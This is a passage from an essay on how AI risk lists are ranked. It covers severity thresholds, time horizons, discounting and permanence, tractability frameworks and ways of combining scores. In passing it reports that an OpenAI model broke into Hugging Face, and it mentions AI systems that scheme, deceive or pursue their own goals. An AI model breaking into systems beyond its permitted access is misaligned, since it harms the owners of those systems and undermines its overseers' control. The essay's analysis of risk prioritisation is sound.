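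The next table applies three of the definitions to four imaginary events, using only the size of the harm and, for California, the conditions above.

| Event | California | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system acting alone carries out a cyberattack that costs $5 billion | Yes | No | No |
| Terrorists release a pathogen made with expert-level AI help, killing 5,000 people | Yes | Yes | No |
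| Thousands of separate AI-assisted frauds cost $150 billion in total | No | No | Yes |
| A pathogen like the terrorists' kills 2 million people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The panel's definition requires more deaths than OpenAI's but a smaller financial loss. OpenAI's thresholds equate one death or grave injury with very roughly $100 million, California's with $20 million, and the panel's with $100,000. A definition with a low financial threshold relative to its death threshold will favour economic risks such as fraud and unemployment.

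Raising the threshold can also reverse the order of two risks. Suppose fraud has a 30% chance of costing more than $1 billion and a 1% chance of costing more than $100 billion, while an engineered pathogen has a 5% chance of costing more than $1 billion and a 4% chance of costing more than $100 billion. Fraud ranks first at the $1 billion threshold, and the pathogen ranks first at $100 billion. A high threshold suits someone trying to prevent the worst disasters, but not a consumer protection agency, because it would remove nearly everything the agency deals with from the list.

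Anthropic doesn't set a numerical threshold for severity, which makes its choices hard to check, but it also doesn't have to justify treating 51 deaths differently from 49. A risk can also be listed without an estimate of its severity. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for three of the four risks in its legal framework, and is still at an early stage of working out how to estimate them for the fourth, harmful manipulation.

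### Two years or ten

A ranking also depends on how far into the future it extends. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks AI against wars, recessions, floods and other global dangers. The Forum, which runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, surveyed people in business, universities, government and other organizations in August and September 2025. It used 1,302 responses, 38% of them from business.

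The World Economic Forum's survey listed 33 risks, including "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which covers intended or unintended harm to individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies from advances in AI. Of the respondents, 1,105 rated the "likely impact (severity)" of at least one risk on a scale from one to seven, over two years and over ten. The AI risk ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the biggest climb of any risk. The Forum suggests that respondents see harm from AI as fairly distant, or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation.

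"Likely impact" combines likelihood with severity, and likelihood depends on the period considered, which helps explain why the time horizon matters so much. Suppose Risk A has a 4% chance of causing a disaster every year. Risk B has a 1% chance in each of the first three years and a 10% chance in every year after that, because the technology behind it is still improving. Over two years, A is more likely to cause a disaster, at 7.8% compared with 2.0% for B. Over five years, B is slightly more likely to cause one, at 21.4% compared with 18.5%, and over ten years the gap widens to 53.6% compared with 33.5%.

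Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon as a compromise. They thought three years would tie experts too closely to what AI could already do, and ten to fifteen would add a lot of uncertainty without making the results more useful. For a particular decision, it is probably better to match the horizon to the time the response takes. A company choosing this year's software tests can look two years ahead, but a government that needs six years to build new laboratories for detecting pathogens would be misled by any ranking that covers only the years before they open.

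The Forum also asked respondents to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came eighth on this question, but 30th in the ranking for the two years to 2028, which averages all respondents' scores. The ranks can differ this much because a small group with a strong view has much less influence on an average than on a count of first choices. Only 4% of respondents, about 50 people, chose AI, and that was enough for eighth place because most of the other risks had even fewer supporters. Part of the gap between severity and concern in the Delphi study may have the same cause, since the experts scored severity but picked their top concerns.

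### Whose losses count

Businesses rank AI much higher when they consider their own losses. The insurer Allianz (2026) surveyed 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories in October and November 2025 for its annual Risk Barometer, including customers, brokers, trade organizations and its own staff. Respondents chose an industry they knew well and named up to three risks they thought most important for the year ahead. AI came second, with 32%, behind cyber incidents. It had been tenth a year earlier, and between tenth and 14th every year since 2021.

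They were thinking mostly of a company's own losses. Allianz sorts these into operational problems such as failed systems, legal problems such as fines and liability, and damage to a company's reputation. For the hospital whose AI agent leaked 4,000 medical records, a business survey would count the fine, the lawsuits and the bad publicity. The patients' loss of privacy would matter only as far as it cost the hospital money.

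The two surveys' results also differ partly because their categories are worded differently. Allianz gives misinformation as an example of an AI risk, while the Forum lists it separately. Misinformation got 7% of the votes in the Forum's question about 2026, against 4% for AI. A combined category would have had 11% and come third, although not all misinformation involves AI.

Allianz can compare the survey with its own claims records. Its *AI Risk* reports that confirmed losses from AI are still limited, and that AI would not yet rank among the biggest causes of loss on claims data alone. It adds that AI probably contributes to many cyberattacks and frauds where nobody can prove its role, and that losses usually lag behind the adoption of a technology. As with prompt injection, people worry more than recorded losses alone would suggest, and under-reporting is a plausible but unproven explanation.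 Because Allianz sells insurance, it benefits when companies worry, which makes its admission that claims are low more credible than its forecast that they will rise.

The Delphi panel considered losses across society and who was most exposed to them. It rated AI users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. It rated developers as moderately vulnerable, mainly through lawsuits, regulation and harm to their reputations, and companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. A developer that ranked risks by its own likely losses could therefore put some of the public's largest risks near the bottom. Among industries, the panel considered information, finance and national security the most exposed. It gave most of the responsibility for managing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

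Jobs are the clearest case. The panel gave unemployment and inequality an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe even with mitigations. When Allianz asked how companies were dealing with automation's effect on their workforce, 40% of respondents said they were replacing low-skilled roles with high-skilled ones. This manages the risk for the employer but harms any worker who loses a job and can't get one of the new ones.

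## Deciding how much permanence counts

Severity scales mostly measure how bad a harm gets, not how long it lasts. The expert panel rated harms up to late 2030, so a worker who finds a new job in 2031 and one who never works again could add the same amount to a risk's score. Anyone ranking risks has to decide whether lasting harms should count for more. The simplest reason to count them for more is that they do damage for longer. They can also take away choices that people would later have wanted, and some leave nobody able to learn from the mistake.

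### Recovery and discounting

A short formula turns the length of a harm into part of its size:

expected loss = *p* × *L* / (*r* + *d*)

Here *p* is the chance that the harm occurs, and *L* is the loss per year when it begins. The recovery rate, *r*, is how fast the loss fades, and the discount rate, *d*, is how much less a loss counts for each year further in the future. If the loss fades steadily, the annual loss after *t* years is *L* × e^(−*rt*), which discounting reduces to *L* × e^(−(*r* + *d*)*t*). Adding this up over all future years gives a total discounted loss of *L* / (*r* + *d*).

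A loss halves about every eight months at a recovery rate of 1, and about every 35 years at a rate of 0.02. A permanent harm has a rate of zero. In the table, Risk A might be a wave of fraud that people soon recover from, and Risk B might be lasting damage to a country's courts.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Loss per year (*L*) | 10 | 2 |
| Recovery rate (*r*) | 1 | 0.02 |
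| Expected loss, no discounting | 5 | 10 |
| Expected loss, discounting at 2% | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Expected loss, discounting at 5% | 4.8 | 2.9 |

Without discounting, B is twice as bad as A, although it is less likely and does less damage each year. At a 5% discount rate, A is clearly worse, and it would still be worse even if B's damage never faded, because B's expected loss would rise only to 4.0. The order flips at a rate of about 2.1%, and economists defend rates above and below that.

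The choice of discount rate therefore determines the top risk, at least in this example. One common reason for discounting is that people in the future will probably be richer, so losing a dollar will hurt them less. That is a good reason to discount money but a poor one to discount deaths. A list that puts money and deaths on one scale, as the expert panel's did, needs either two rates or an argument for using the same one.

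### Lost choices and lost lessons

The idea that losing choices is itself a harm comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how much people will value it. People can still build on preserved land later, but they can't restore it once they've built. Preserving it is therefore worth something extra, which economists call option value or quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if people are uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and waiting would teach them something.

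Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which it can't recall once strangers have copied them. The model has a 60% chance of being harmless, in which case publishing it brings benefits worth 100, and a 40% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it does harm worth 120. Publishing today has an expected value of 12 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120), which is better than never publishing. But if the company could find out whether the model is dangerous by testing it for a year, and the delay would reduce the benefits to 90, it could wait and publish only a harmless model. Waiting would then be worth 54 (0.6 × 90). If the company learned nothing from the tests, waiting and then publishing would be worth only 6 (0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 120), so the option value is 48 (54 − 6).

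In a ranking, permanence mostly affects which risks can wait. If two risks have the same expected loss, a company can leave the reversible one until next year, because it can still repair the damage if it underestimated that risk.

Option value doesn't always favour caution. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as when someone buys equipment that has only one use. A government that builds laboratories for a danger that never arrives can't get all its money back. There may also be options between acting fully and not acting, and *Information and the concept of option value* shows that some of the theory's conclusions change when people can choose how far to go. The company could let a few hundred vetted researchers use the model on the company's own servers. It would learn from what they did, perhaps more than from its own tests, and could withdraw their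 access.

A permanent catastrophe can also leave no one able to learn from it. Bostrom (2002) argues in *Existential Risks* that trial and error shaped people's attitudes to danger, through long experience of hazards such as epidemics, car accidents and wars. Trial and error requires survivors who can change what they do next time. OpenAI could learn this way after one of its models broke into Hugging Face because the damage was limited. The company then extended its monitoring beyond the work it had considered riskiest.

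### The existential-risk argument

Bostrom, a philosopher, defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He classes a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as "endurable" rather than existential, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a similar definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, which covers extinction and any irreversible decline in humanity's potential.

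The argument for putting such risks first is based on the size of the future. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes a thought experiment by Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the reverse. His reason was that civilization is only a few thousand years old and Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

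Bostrom calculates that if Earth could support a billion people for a billion years, each living about a century, extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

The calculation assumes that a life has the same value whenever it is lived, so the discount rate is zero. At a rate of 1%, a billion years count for as much as 100 undiscounted years (1 / 0.01), and the same reduction in risk is worth ten lives. That rate is hard to defend for lives, since one death today would count as much as about 22,000 deaths in a thousand years. But even someone who rejects discounting has to account for the chance that humanity dies out for another reason. Bostrom says that estimates of 10% to 20% for total existential risk this century are fairly typical. If the risk stayed at that level every century, humanity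 would have roughly 450 to 950 years left on average, and the reduction would be worth fewer than 100 lives.

The very large figures therefore depend on humanity becoming much safer after the present danger and staying safe. People who expect this have a strong reason to put permanent risks far ahead of all others. Those who expect the danger to continue indefinitely have a weaker reason, though extinction would still be the worst outcome on the list because it would kill the billions of people already alive.

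### Slow harms that become fixed

A permanent harm doesn't have to be sudden, and a sudden one is often reversible.

| | People can recover | The harm lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A cyberattack closes hospitals for a week | An engineered pandemic kills millions |
| Slow | Unemployment rises until retraining catches up | People lose their influence over governments |

Bostrom's 2002 classification already included slow disasters. He called sudden extinction a "bang" and a gradual but irrevocable loss of everything people value a "whimper". Ord, by contrast, treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", in a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes to illustrate the usual view of AI. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse.

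Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals have taken over badly secured household devices. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't organize a response. In a healthier society, the same attack might have caused severe disruption for only about a month.

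The earlier harms matter because they lower the recovery rate. Suppose new harms add one unit of damage each year and society repairs half of all existing damage. The total then levels off at two units. If years of strain reduce repairs to a tenth of the damage, the total climbs towards ten units even though the yearly harm hasn't changed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence with no trigger and perhaps no visible collapse. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to run. In the United States, for example, wages make up around 60% of economic output, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI replaced most workers, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have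 less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

In relative disempowerment, the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable and the economy grows, but they have less and less say in how it develops. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems can outbid them.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible" without any AI system seizing power, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. They doubt that one part of society could rescue another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would become dependent on the state just as it stopped depending on them, so the problem would move from the economy to politics. Countries that held back from using AI might also fall behind those that didn't.

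*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives gradual loss of control its own category. It describes the risk as unintentional and arising from many AI systems rather than one. Much of the work of managing it would come after release, in deciding how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs. A list based on tests of one model at a time would probably miss it.

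### Slow harms under OpenAI's entry test

OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" condition admits slow harms if they last, but its tracked list includes no such harms. Self-improvement comes closest, and even there OpenAI is worried about speed.

OpenAI's other conditions are the main reason its framework excludes relative disempowerment. Relative disempowerment might kill nobody and happen while the economy grows, so it could be permanent without reaching OpenAI's level for severe harm. It would also be hard to measure by testing a model's abilities, because it depends on how millions of organizations use many models. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, such as AI's share of national output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. A government could collect these figures more easily than an AI company. OpenAI may be right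 to leave such risks out of a framework for releasing models, but then somebody else has to list them.

### Limits on the extra weight

A ranking can easily count permanence twice. The formula already includes duration, so a bonus for permanence needs a separate justification, such as the loss of future options or of the chance to learn from the mistake. Some severity scales also include permanence. The expert panel's scale did so for authoritarian rule, so a bonus for power centralization would partly repeat the panel's judgement.

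More fundamentally, permanence is hard to establish in advance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both rely on feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the trend. Because people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, Jedlička considers a steady slide without serious opposition unlikely. The likelihood of opposition undermines confident claims that a slow harm will be irreversible. It doesn't make the future safe, since Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict.

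Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This shows how fast a shock can spread, but not that recovery would fail. Kulveit and colleagues reply more convincingly that even the worst regimes of the past needed people, which limited how far they could go, and that a state run by AI might not need them. We can't test this against history, because no state has ever been able to do without its people. Resistance would be most likely to work early, while governments still need workers and soldiers.

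Permanence can matter even when it is uncertain. Suppose a risk has a 10% chance of occurring and would cause a loss of 2 units a year. Society has a 90% chance of recovering quickly, at a rate of 0.5 a year, and a 10% chance of recovering very slowly, at 0.005. Without discounting, the expected loss is 0.4 in the quick case and 40 in the slow one, for a weighted average of about 4.4. The slow case accounts for over 90% of that average, even though it is unlikely. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the average falls to about 0.7, and the two cases contribute about equally. A publisher can show this range instead of labelling the risk "permanent" or "reversible".

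The same arithmetic leads people to worry that remote scenarios will crowd out frequent harms. Bostrom writes that one might conclude that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives. A security team that accepted this would always put existential risk ahead of fixing data leaks. Bostrom responds that preventing existential catastrophe first is only a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and that other moral ends exist. This answer is enough for the hospital in the earlier example, which has duties to its own patients, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on each kind of risk.

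Unreliable estimates are a stronger reason to limit the weight given to permanence. Bostrom observes that when an analysis gives a disaster a tiny probability, most of the risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose the estimate is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The overall probability is then about one in a million. Such errors also mean that nobody can distinguish a safety project that lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point from one that raises it by the same amount. It seems reasonable to give permanence a large weight only when the threat model is good enough to show which actions would reduce the risk.

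Giving permanence extra weight can also lower the ranking of harms that are reversible individually but weaken society when they keep happening. A taxonomy can correct for this by scoring the whole series as well as the single incident, and by checking whether recovery is slowing. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system, but accepts that researchers still don't know which early warning signs to look for. Recovery time is a plausible place to start. If hospitals needed a week to restore their systems after the first cyberattack and a month after the fifth, the risk should move up the ranking even if each attack did no more initial damage than the one before.

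## Deciding how much tractability counts

A likely, severe and permanent risk can still be a poor choice for extra funding, because the money might do little to reduce it. Suppose Risk A has an expected harm of 1,000 units, and people already spend $100 million a year on it. Doubling that spending would remove 1% of the harm, or 10 units. Risk B has an expected harm of 100 units, and people spend $2 million a year on it. Doubling that would remove 10% of the harm, which is also 10 units. Each extra dollar would therefore remove 50 times as much harm if spent on Risk B, even though Risk A is ten times larger.

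### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual tool for this comparison comes from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to spend money and careers. According to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 while working on grant-making. Owen Cotton-Barratt devised a quantitative version in late 2014, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours later adopted. It has three factors:

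- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. The table shows this calculation for the two risks above, in millions of dollars.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (harm removed per 1% solved) | 10 | 1 |
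| Tractability (% solved per 1% more resources) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness (% more resources per extra $1 million) | 1 | 50 |
| Harm removed per extra $1 million | 0.1 | 5 |

In practice the inputs are rough. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a tenfold difference, so that users can add scores instead of multiplying. The charity has reasonable confidence in a difference of four points or more, and regards three or less as a close call. The 50-fold difference between A and B comes to 3.4 points, just short of the four needed for reasonable confidence.

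One objection is that tractability and neglectedness overlap. People often call a problem tractable if a given sum would solve a lot of it. That depends partly on how much others have already spent, so adding a score for neglectedness counts the same fact twice. 80,000 Hours removed the double counting by replacing its qualitative score for tractability, which it calls solvability, with the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. But with the new definition, anyone who knows all three factors already knows what an extra dollar would achieve, and could perhaps have estimated that directly. Splitting the estimate into parts helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

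Tractability is usually the hardest factor to judge because, according to 80,000 Hours, it requires predicting the future, whereas the other factors mostly require measuring things that exist. Past malaria programmes show roughly what more money would achieve, but reducing many AI risks requires techniques that nobody has invented, so their tractability scores are guesses.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the framework, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. A neglected problem is a good opportunity if returns diminish, because the first people to work on it can take the easiest gains. But some problems don't work like that. The first $10 million spent on a tamper-proof module for storing a model's weights may be wasted unless someone provides a second $10 million to finish it, because half a module protects nothing. 80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are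 the norm, but accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for neglecting the problem. A risk may instead have no funding because capable people looked at it and found no way to start.

### Asking experts what effort would achieve

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, asked 76 experts whether 27 measures that developers could take would work against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. It did not ask what the measures would cost. Sharing reports of safety incidents did best, with 70% to 91% of the experts agreeing that it would be effective, depending on the risk. The figures were 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release and 62% to 87% for outside audits.

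At least 91% of the experts thought each measure was technically feasible, so their feasibility ratings did little to distinguish the measures. The survey assumed that the law would require the measures, companies would carry them out well and competent regulators would oversee them. It therefore shows what experts thought a well-run measure could do, which may be far more than another million dollars of funding would achieve. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a later attempt to classify such measures, doesn't evaluate their effectiveness or cost.

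In *Expert Survey*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Only 53 took part, between December 2024 and March 2025. They chose the fields they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from one to five. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise".

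The table shows the five areas with the most promise, followed by three that scored well on importance but much lower on tractability.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the abilities that emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests of help with weapons of mass destruction | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
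| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 |
| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

The order at the top is fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the leading area, and if one of them had answered four instead of five, that area would have come third. The ranking leaves out another 29 areas because too few people rated them. The respondents were also rating their own fields, and a researcher who builds tests may sincerely believe that tests matter and deserve more money.

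The choice of $10 million over two years also affects the result. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it counts against areas that need more money or time, and they recommend larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for work such as supply chain security. A low score means that $10 million wouldn't achieve much in an area, though $100 million might still be well spent there.

A more recent study also takes account of how many people are already at work. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, scored 68 possible projects. Fourteen people at a workshop rated their importance, seven other experts estimated the effort each would take, and two researchers counted existing efforts. The formula was:

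cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The 1 stands for the new project. If three groups are already working on a problem, a fourth group gets a quarter of the value under the formula.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
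| Confidential computing (hardware that protects models and data in use) | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Online library of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Going by the scores, auditing protocols are the only project in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. The library ranked first for cost-effectiveness despite having the lowest importance of the 20 projects whose scores appear in the paper, because the estimates of effort and existing work varied far more than the ratings of importance. Confidential computing was rated about five times as important as the library, but the denominator of its cost-effectiveness formula, calculated by dividing importance by cost-effectiveness, is roughly 2,000, compared with about 4 for the library. Gekker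 and colleagues say that the count of existing efforts had the least influence of the three factors, so the cost-effectiveness ranking probably depends mostly on seven people's estimates of effort.

Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells auditing and red-teaming services, and projects on those subjects came second and third for cost-effectiveness. The authors disclosed this, and RAND, the research institute that worked on the study with Irregular, had independent reviewers check whether the method favoured such interests. A reader might still want a second panel to repeat the effort estimates.

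The 2025 and 2026 studies support each other on one point, the rating of confidential computing. O'Brien and colleagues also found it important (4.57) but less tractable (3.43), so its place among the important but difficult projects doesn't depend on one small panel. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) chose its priorities differently, by combining earlier proposals and revising the text until it reflected broad agreement among conference participants. That is a reasonable way to write a shared agenda, but agreement that a topic matters doesn't show how much more money would achieve.

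### What the fall under "pragmatic mitigations" measures

Experts in the Delphi study rated each risk with and without pragmatic mitigations, and the difference seems to measure tractability. With mitigations, their estimated chance of catastrophe fell by eight to ten percentage points for four of the larger risks: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

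Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons why the larger risks fell furthest. Experts may have thought those risks were more tractable, mitigations may already have been under way, or the larger risks may have had further to fall. If mitigations halved every risk, one that started at 20% would fall by ten percentage points and one that started at 10% would fall by five, even though both were equally tractable. The study's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

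Measuring the fall as a share of the starting figure rules out the simplest version of the third explanation. On that measure, the figure for competitive dynamics fell by nearly 60% and the figures for the other three risks by around 45%. It is odd that a race between companies and states would be the easiest of the four to fix. Some experts may have imagined an international agreement that others would not have called pragmatic.

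The fall in percentage points is still useful because it combines the size of a risk with the share that mitigations would remove, which is closer to the value of working on the risk than to tractability alone. But neither version includes cost, so a ten-point fall for $1 billion would look the same as a ten-point fall for $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues considered specifying the effort, for example as a percentage of GDP, but worried that experts would fixate on a number without knowing what it meant in practice. They write that their study "leaves this tractability untouched", and propose another Delphi study on how well specific mitigations work.

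### Tractability as a hidden entry test

Many lists factor in tractability without scoring it. A risk gets on the list because somebody has a test or a fix for it. OpenAI does this openly with its "measurable" condition, but other companies often don't say whether they do the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 companies and found that nine monitor between two and four areas of risk. Most don't explain why they chose some risks and excluded others, and none publishes the probability or severity scores behind its choices. Some excluded risks may be large ones that the company didn't know how to address.

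There is a good case for listing only risks that people can act on. A developer with two weeks before a release needs to know which flaws to repair, and any other entry would only take up space. Readers may also learn to ignore a list full of insoluble problems. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and gets little direct research. Many scientists think ageing is very hard to slow, which is a serious reason to work on something else.

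The argument against counting tractability is that hard problems stay off the list, get no funding, and so stay hard. Suppose a funder has ten grants of $1 million to give, one a year. A grant for Risk B in the earlier example removes 5 units of harm, while a grant for Risk A removes only 0.1, because nobody has a good method. A funder who ranks risks by immediate return picks B every year and removes 50 units in total. The funder could instead spend the first three grants on research into A, with a 20% chance of finding a method that removes 20 units per grant. If the research succeeds, the other seven grants go to A and remove 140 units. If it fails, they go to B and remove 35. The expected total is 56 units (0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 35), which is more than 50, but a funder who considers only the next year's return would never choose this plan.

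"Intractable" can also mean just that the list's publisher can't do much about the risk. A software team can't deter a foreign government from stealing a model, but its own government might be able to. Saeri and colleagues observe that a catastrophic risk with no effective mitigation may call for a different kind of response, such as restricting deployment, pausing frontier development or helping society adapt. If the publisher drops such a risk because of its low tractability, the people who could take those steps may never see it on the list.

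### Two columns

A publisher can avoid most of these problems by printing the size of each risk and the value of working on it in separate columns. If size and tractability are each rated from one to five and multiplied into a single score, a large risk that is hard to reduce (five and one) scores the same as a small risk that is easy to reduce (one and five). The first might justify keeping a model off the market, while the second might need an afternoon's work.

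Which column a reader needs depends on the decision they face. A regulator deciding whether to allow a system should look at the size of its risks, because being unable to reduce a danger doesn't make it acceptable. A foundation with $10 million to give away should look mainly at the value of the work it could fund. Gekker and colleagues come close to this rule by publishing separate top tens for importance and cost-effectiveness. But they score projects rather than risks, and one project may reduce several risks, so their importance column doesn't give the size of any particular risk. Their summary table of cost-effective projects also leaves out auditing protocols, which already appear in the importance table, so a reader who checks only the cost-effectiveness table misses the project with the second-highest score.

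In the column for the value of work, the publisher should state whose effort the estimate is based on, how much effort, and over what period, since $10 million from a charity and a new law can have very different effects on the same risk. Where nobody has a usable estimate, the publisher should write "unknown" rather than a low number, which would discourage the research that could produce a better estimate.

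## Combining the criteria into one order

Even if a publisher prints the size of each risk and the value of working on it in separate columns, it has to calculate both from other figures. The method can change which risk comes first, even when everyone agrees on the inputs. The table gives invented figures for four risks. The losses can be in any unit, such as millions of dollars.

| Risk | Chance per year | Loss per year | Years the harm lasts | Share a fixed budget removes | Expected loss | Expected loss removed |
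|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Large cyberattack | 0.05 | 100 | 1 | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Entrenched concentration of power | 0.02 | 20 | 50 | 2% | 20 | 0.4 |
| Fraud | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |

The expected loss is the chance times the loss per year times the number of years, so for concentration of power it is 0.02 × 20 × 50, or 20. The last column is the expected loss times the share that the budget removes. For simplicity, the harm stays constant while it lasts and future losses count in full, unlike in the recovery-rate formula.

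Each of the four risks ranks first on a different measure. The leak is the most likely, the cyberattack does the most damage in a year, the concentration of power has the largest expected loss, and spending on fraud removes the most loss. Four people who agree on every fact in the table could therefore each put a different risk first.

### Multiplying

Multiplying chance by loss treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as being as bad as a certain loss of 10. That is reasonable for a government that faces thousands of small, separate risks, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out. It is much less reasonable for a hospital that would have to close if it lost 1,000, or for a catastrophe that a country couldn't recover from.

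Multiplying scores also requires scales on which twice the score means twice the likelihood or severity, and one-to-five scales rarely work that way. Suppose each step up a likelihood scale means five times the chance, and each step up a severity scale means five times the loss. A risk that scores five for likelihood and one for severity then has the same expected loss as a risk that scores three on both, because it is 25 times as likely and 1/25 as severe. Multiplying the scores gives 5 for the first risk and 9 for the second. Adding them gives 6 for both, which is correct because one step on either scale multiplies the expected loss by five.

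*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) collects errors of this kind. An ordinal scale shows which of two things is larger but not by how much. The paper recommends replacing ordinal scores with probability distributions and ranges of real quantities.

### Adding weighted scores

Some organizations give each criterion a weight and add up the weighted scores. For the four risks, the highest figure in each input column gets 10 points and the others get points in proportion. The table shows the totals with equal weights, and then with 40% on one criterion and 20% on each of the others.

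| Weights | Data leak | Cyberattack | Concentration of power | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 40% on chance | 4.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 40% on loss per year | 2.4 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 40% on duration | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Fraud leads with equal weights, but raising the weight on one criterion from 25% to 40% can put any of the other three risks first. Few people could explain why a criterion should get 25% rather than 40%. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the management blog Eight to Late, also argues, drawing on a book by Hubbard, that both the scores and the weights can be highly subjective, although many standards endorse the method.

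A more basic problem with adding likelihood to severity is that a high score on one can make up for a zero on the other. If the cyberattack became impossible, its equally weighted total would fall only from 3.1 to 3.0, while its expected loss would fall from 5 to zero.

Weighted sums make more sense for things that add up. If one attack costs a hospital $2 million and injures three patients, the total harm is the money plus the injuries, and the weight is the value someone puts on an injury. A weighted sum can also make sense for averaging two imperfect estimates of the same thing, which is closer to what OWASP does with votes and incidents.

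### Putting the worst case first

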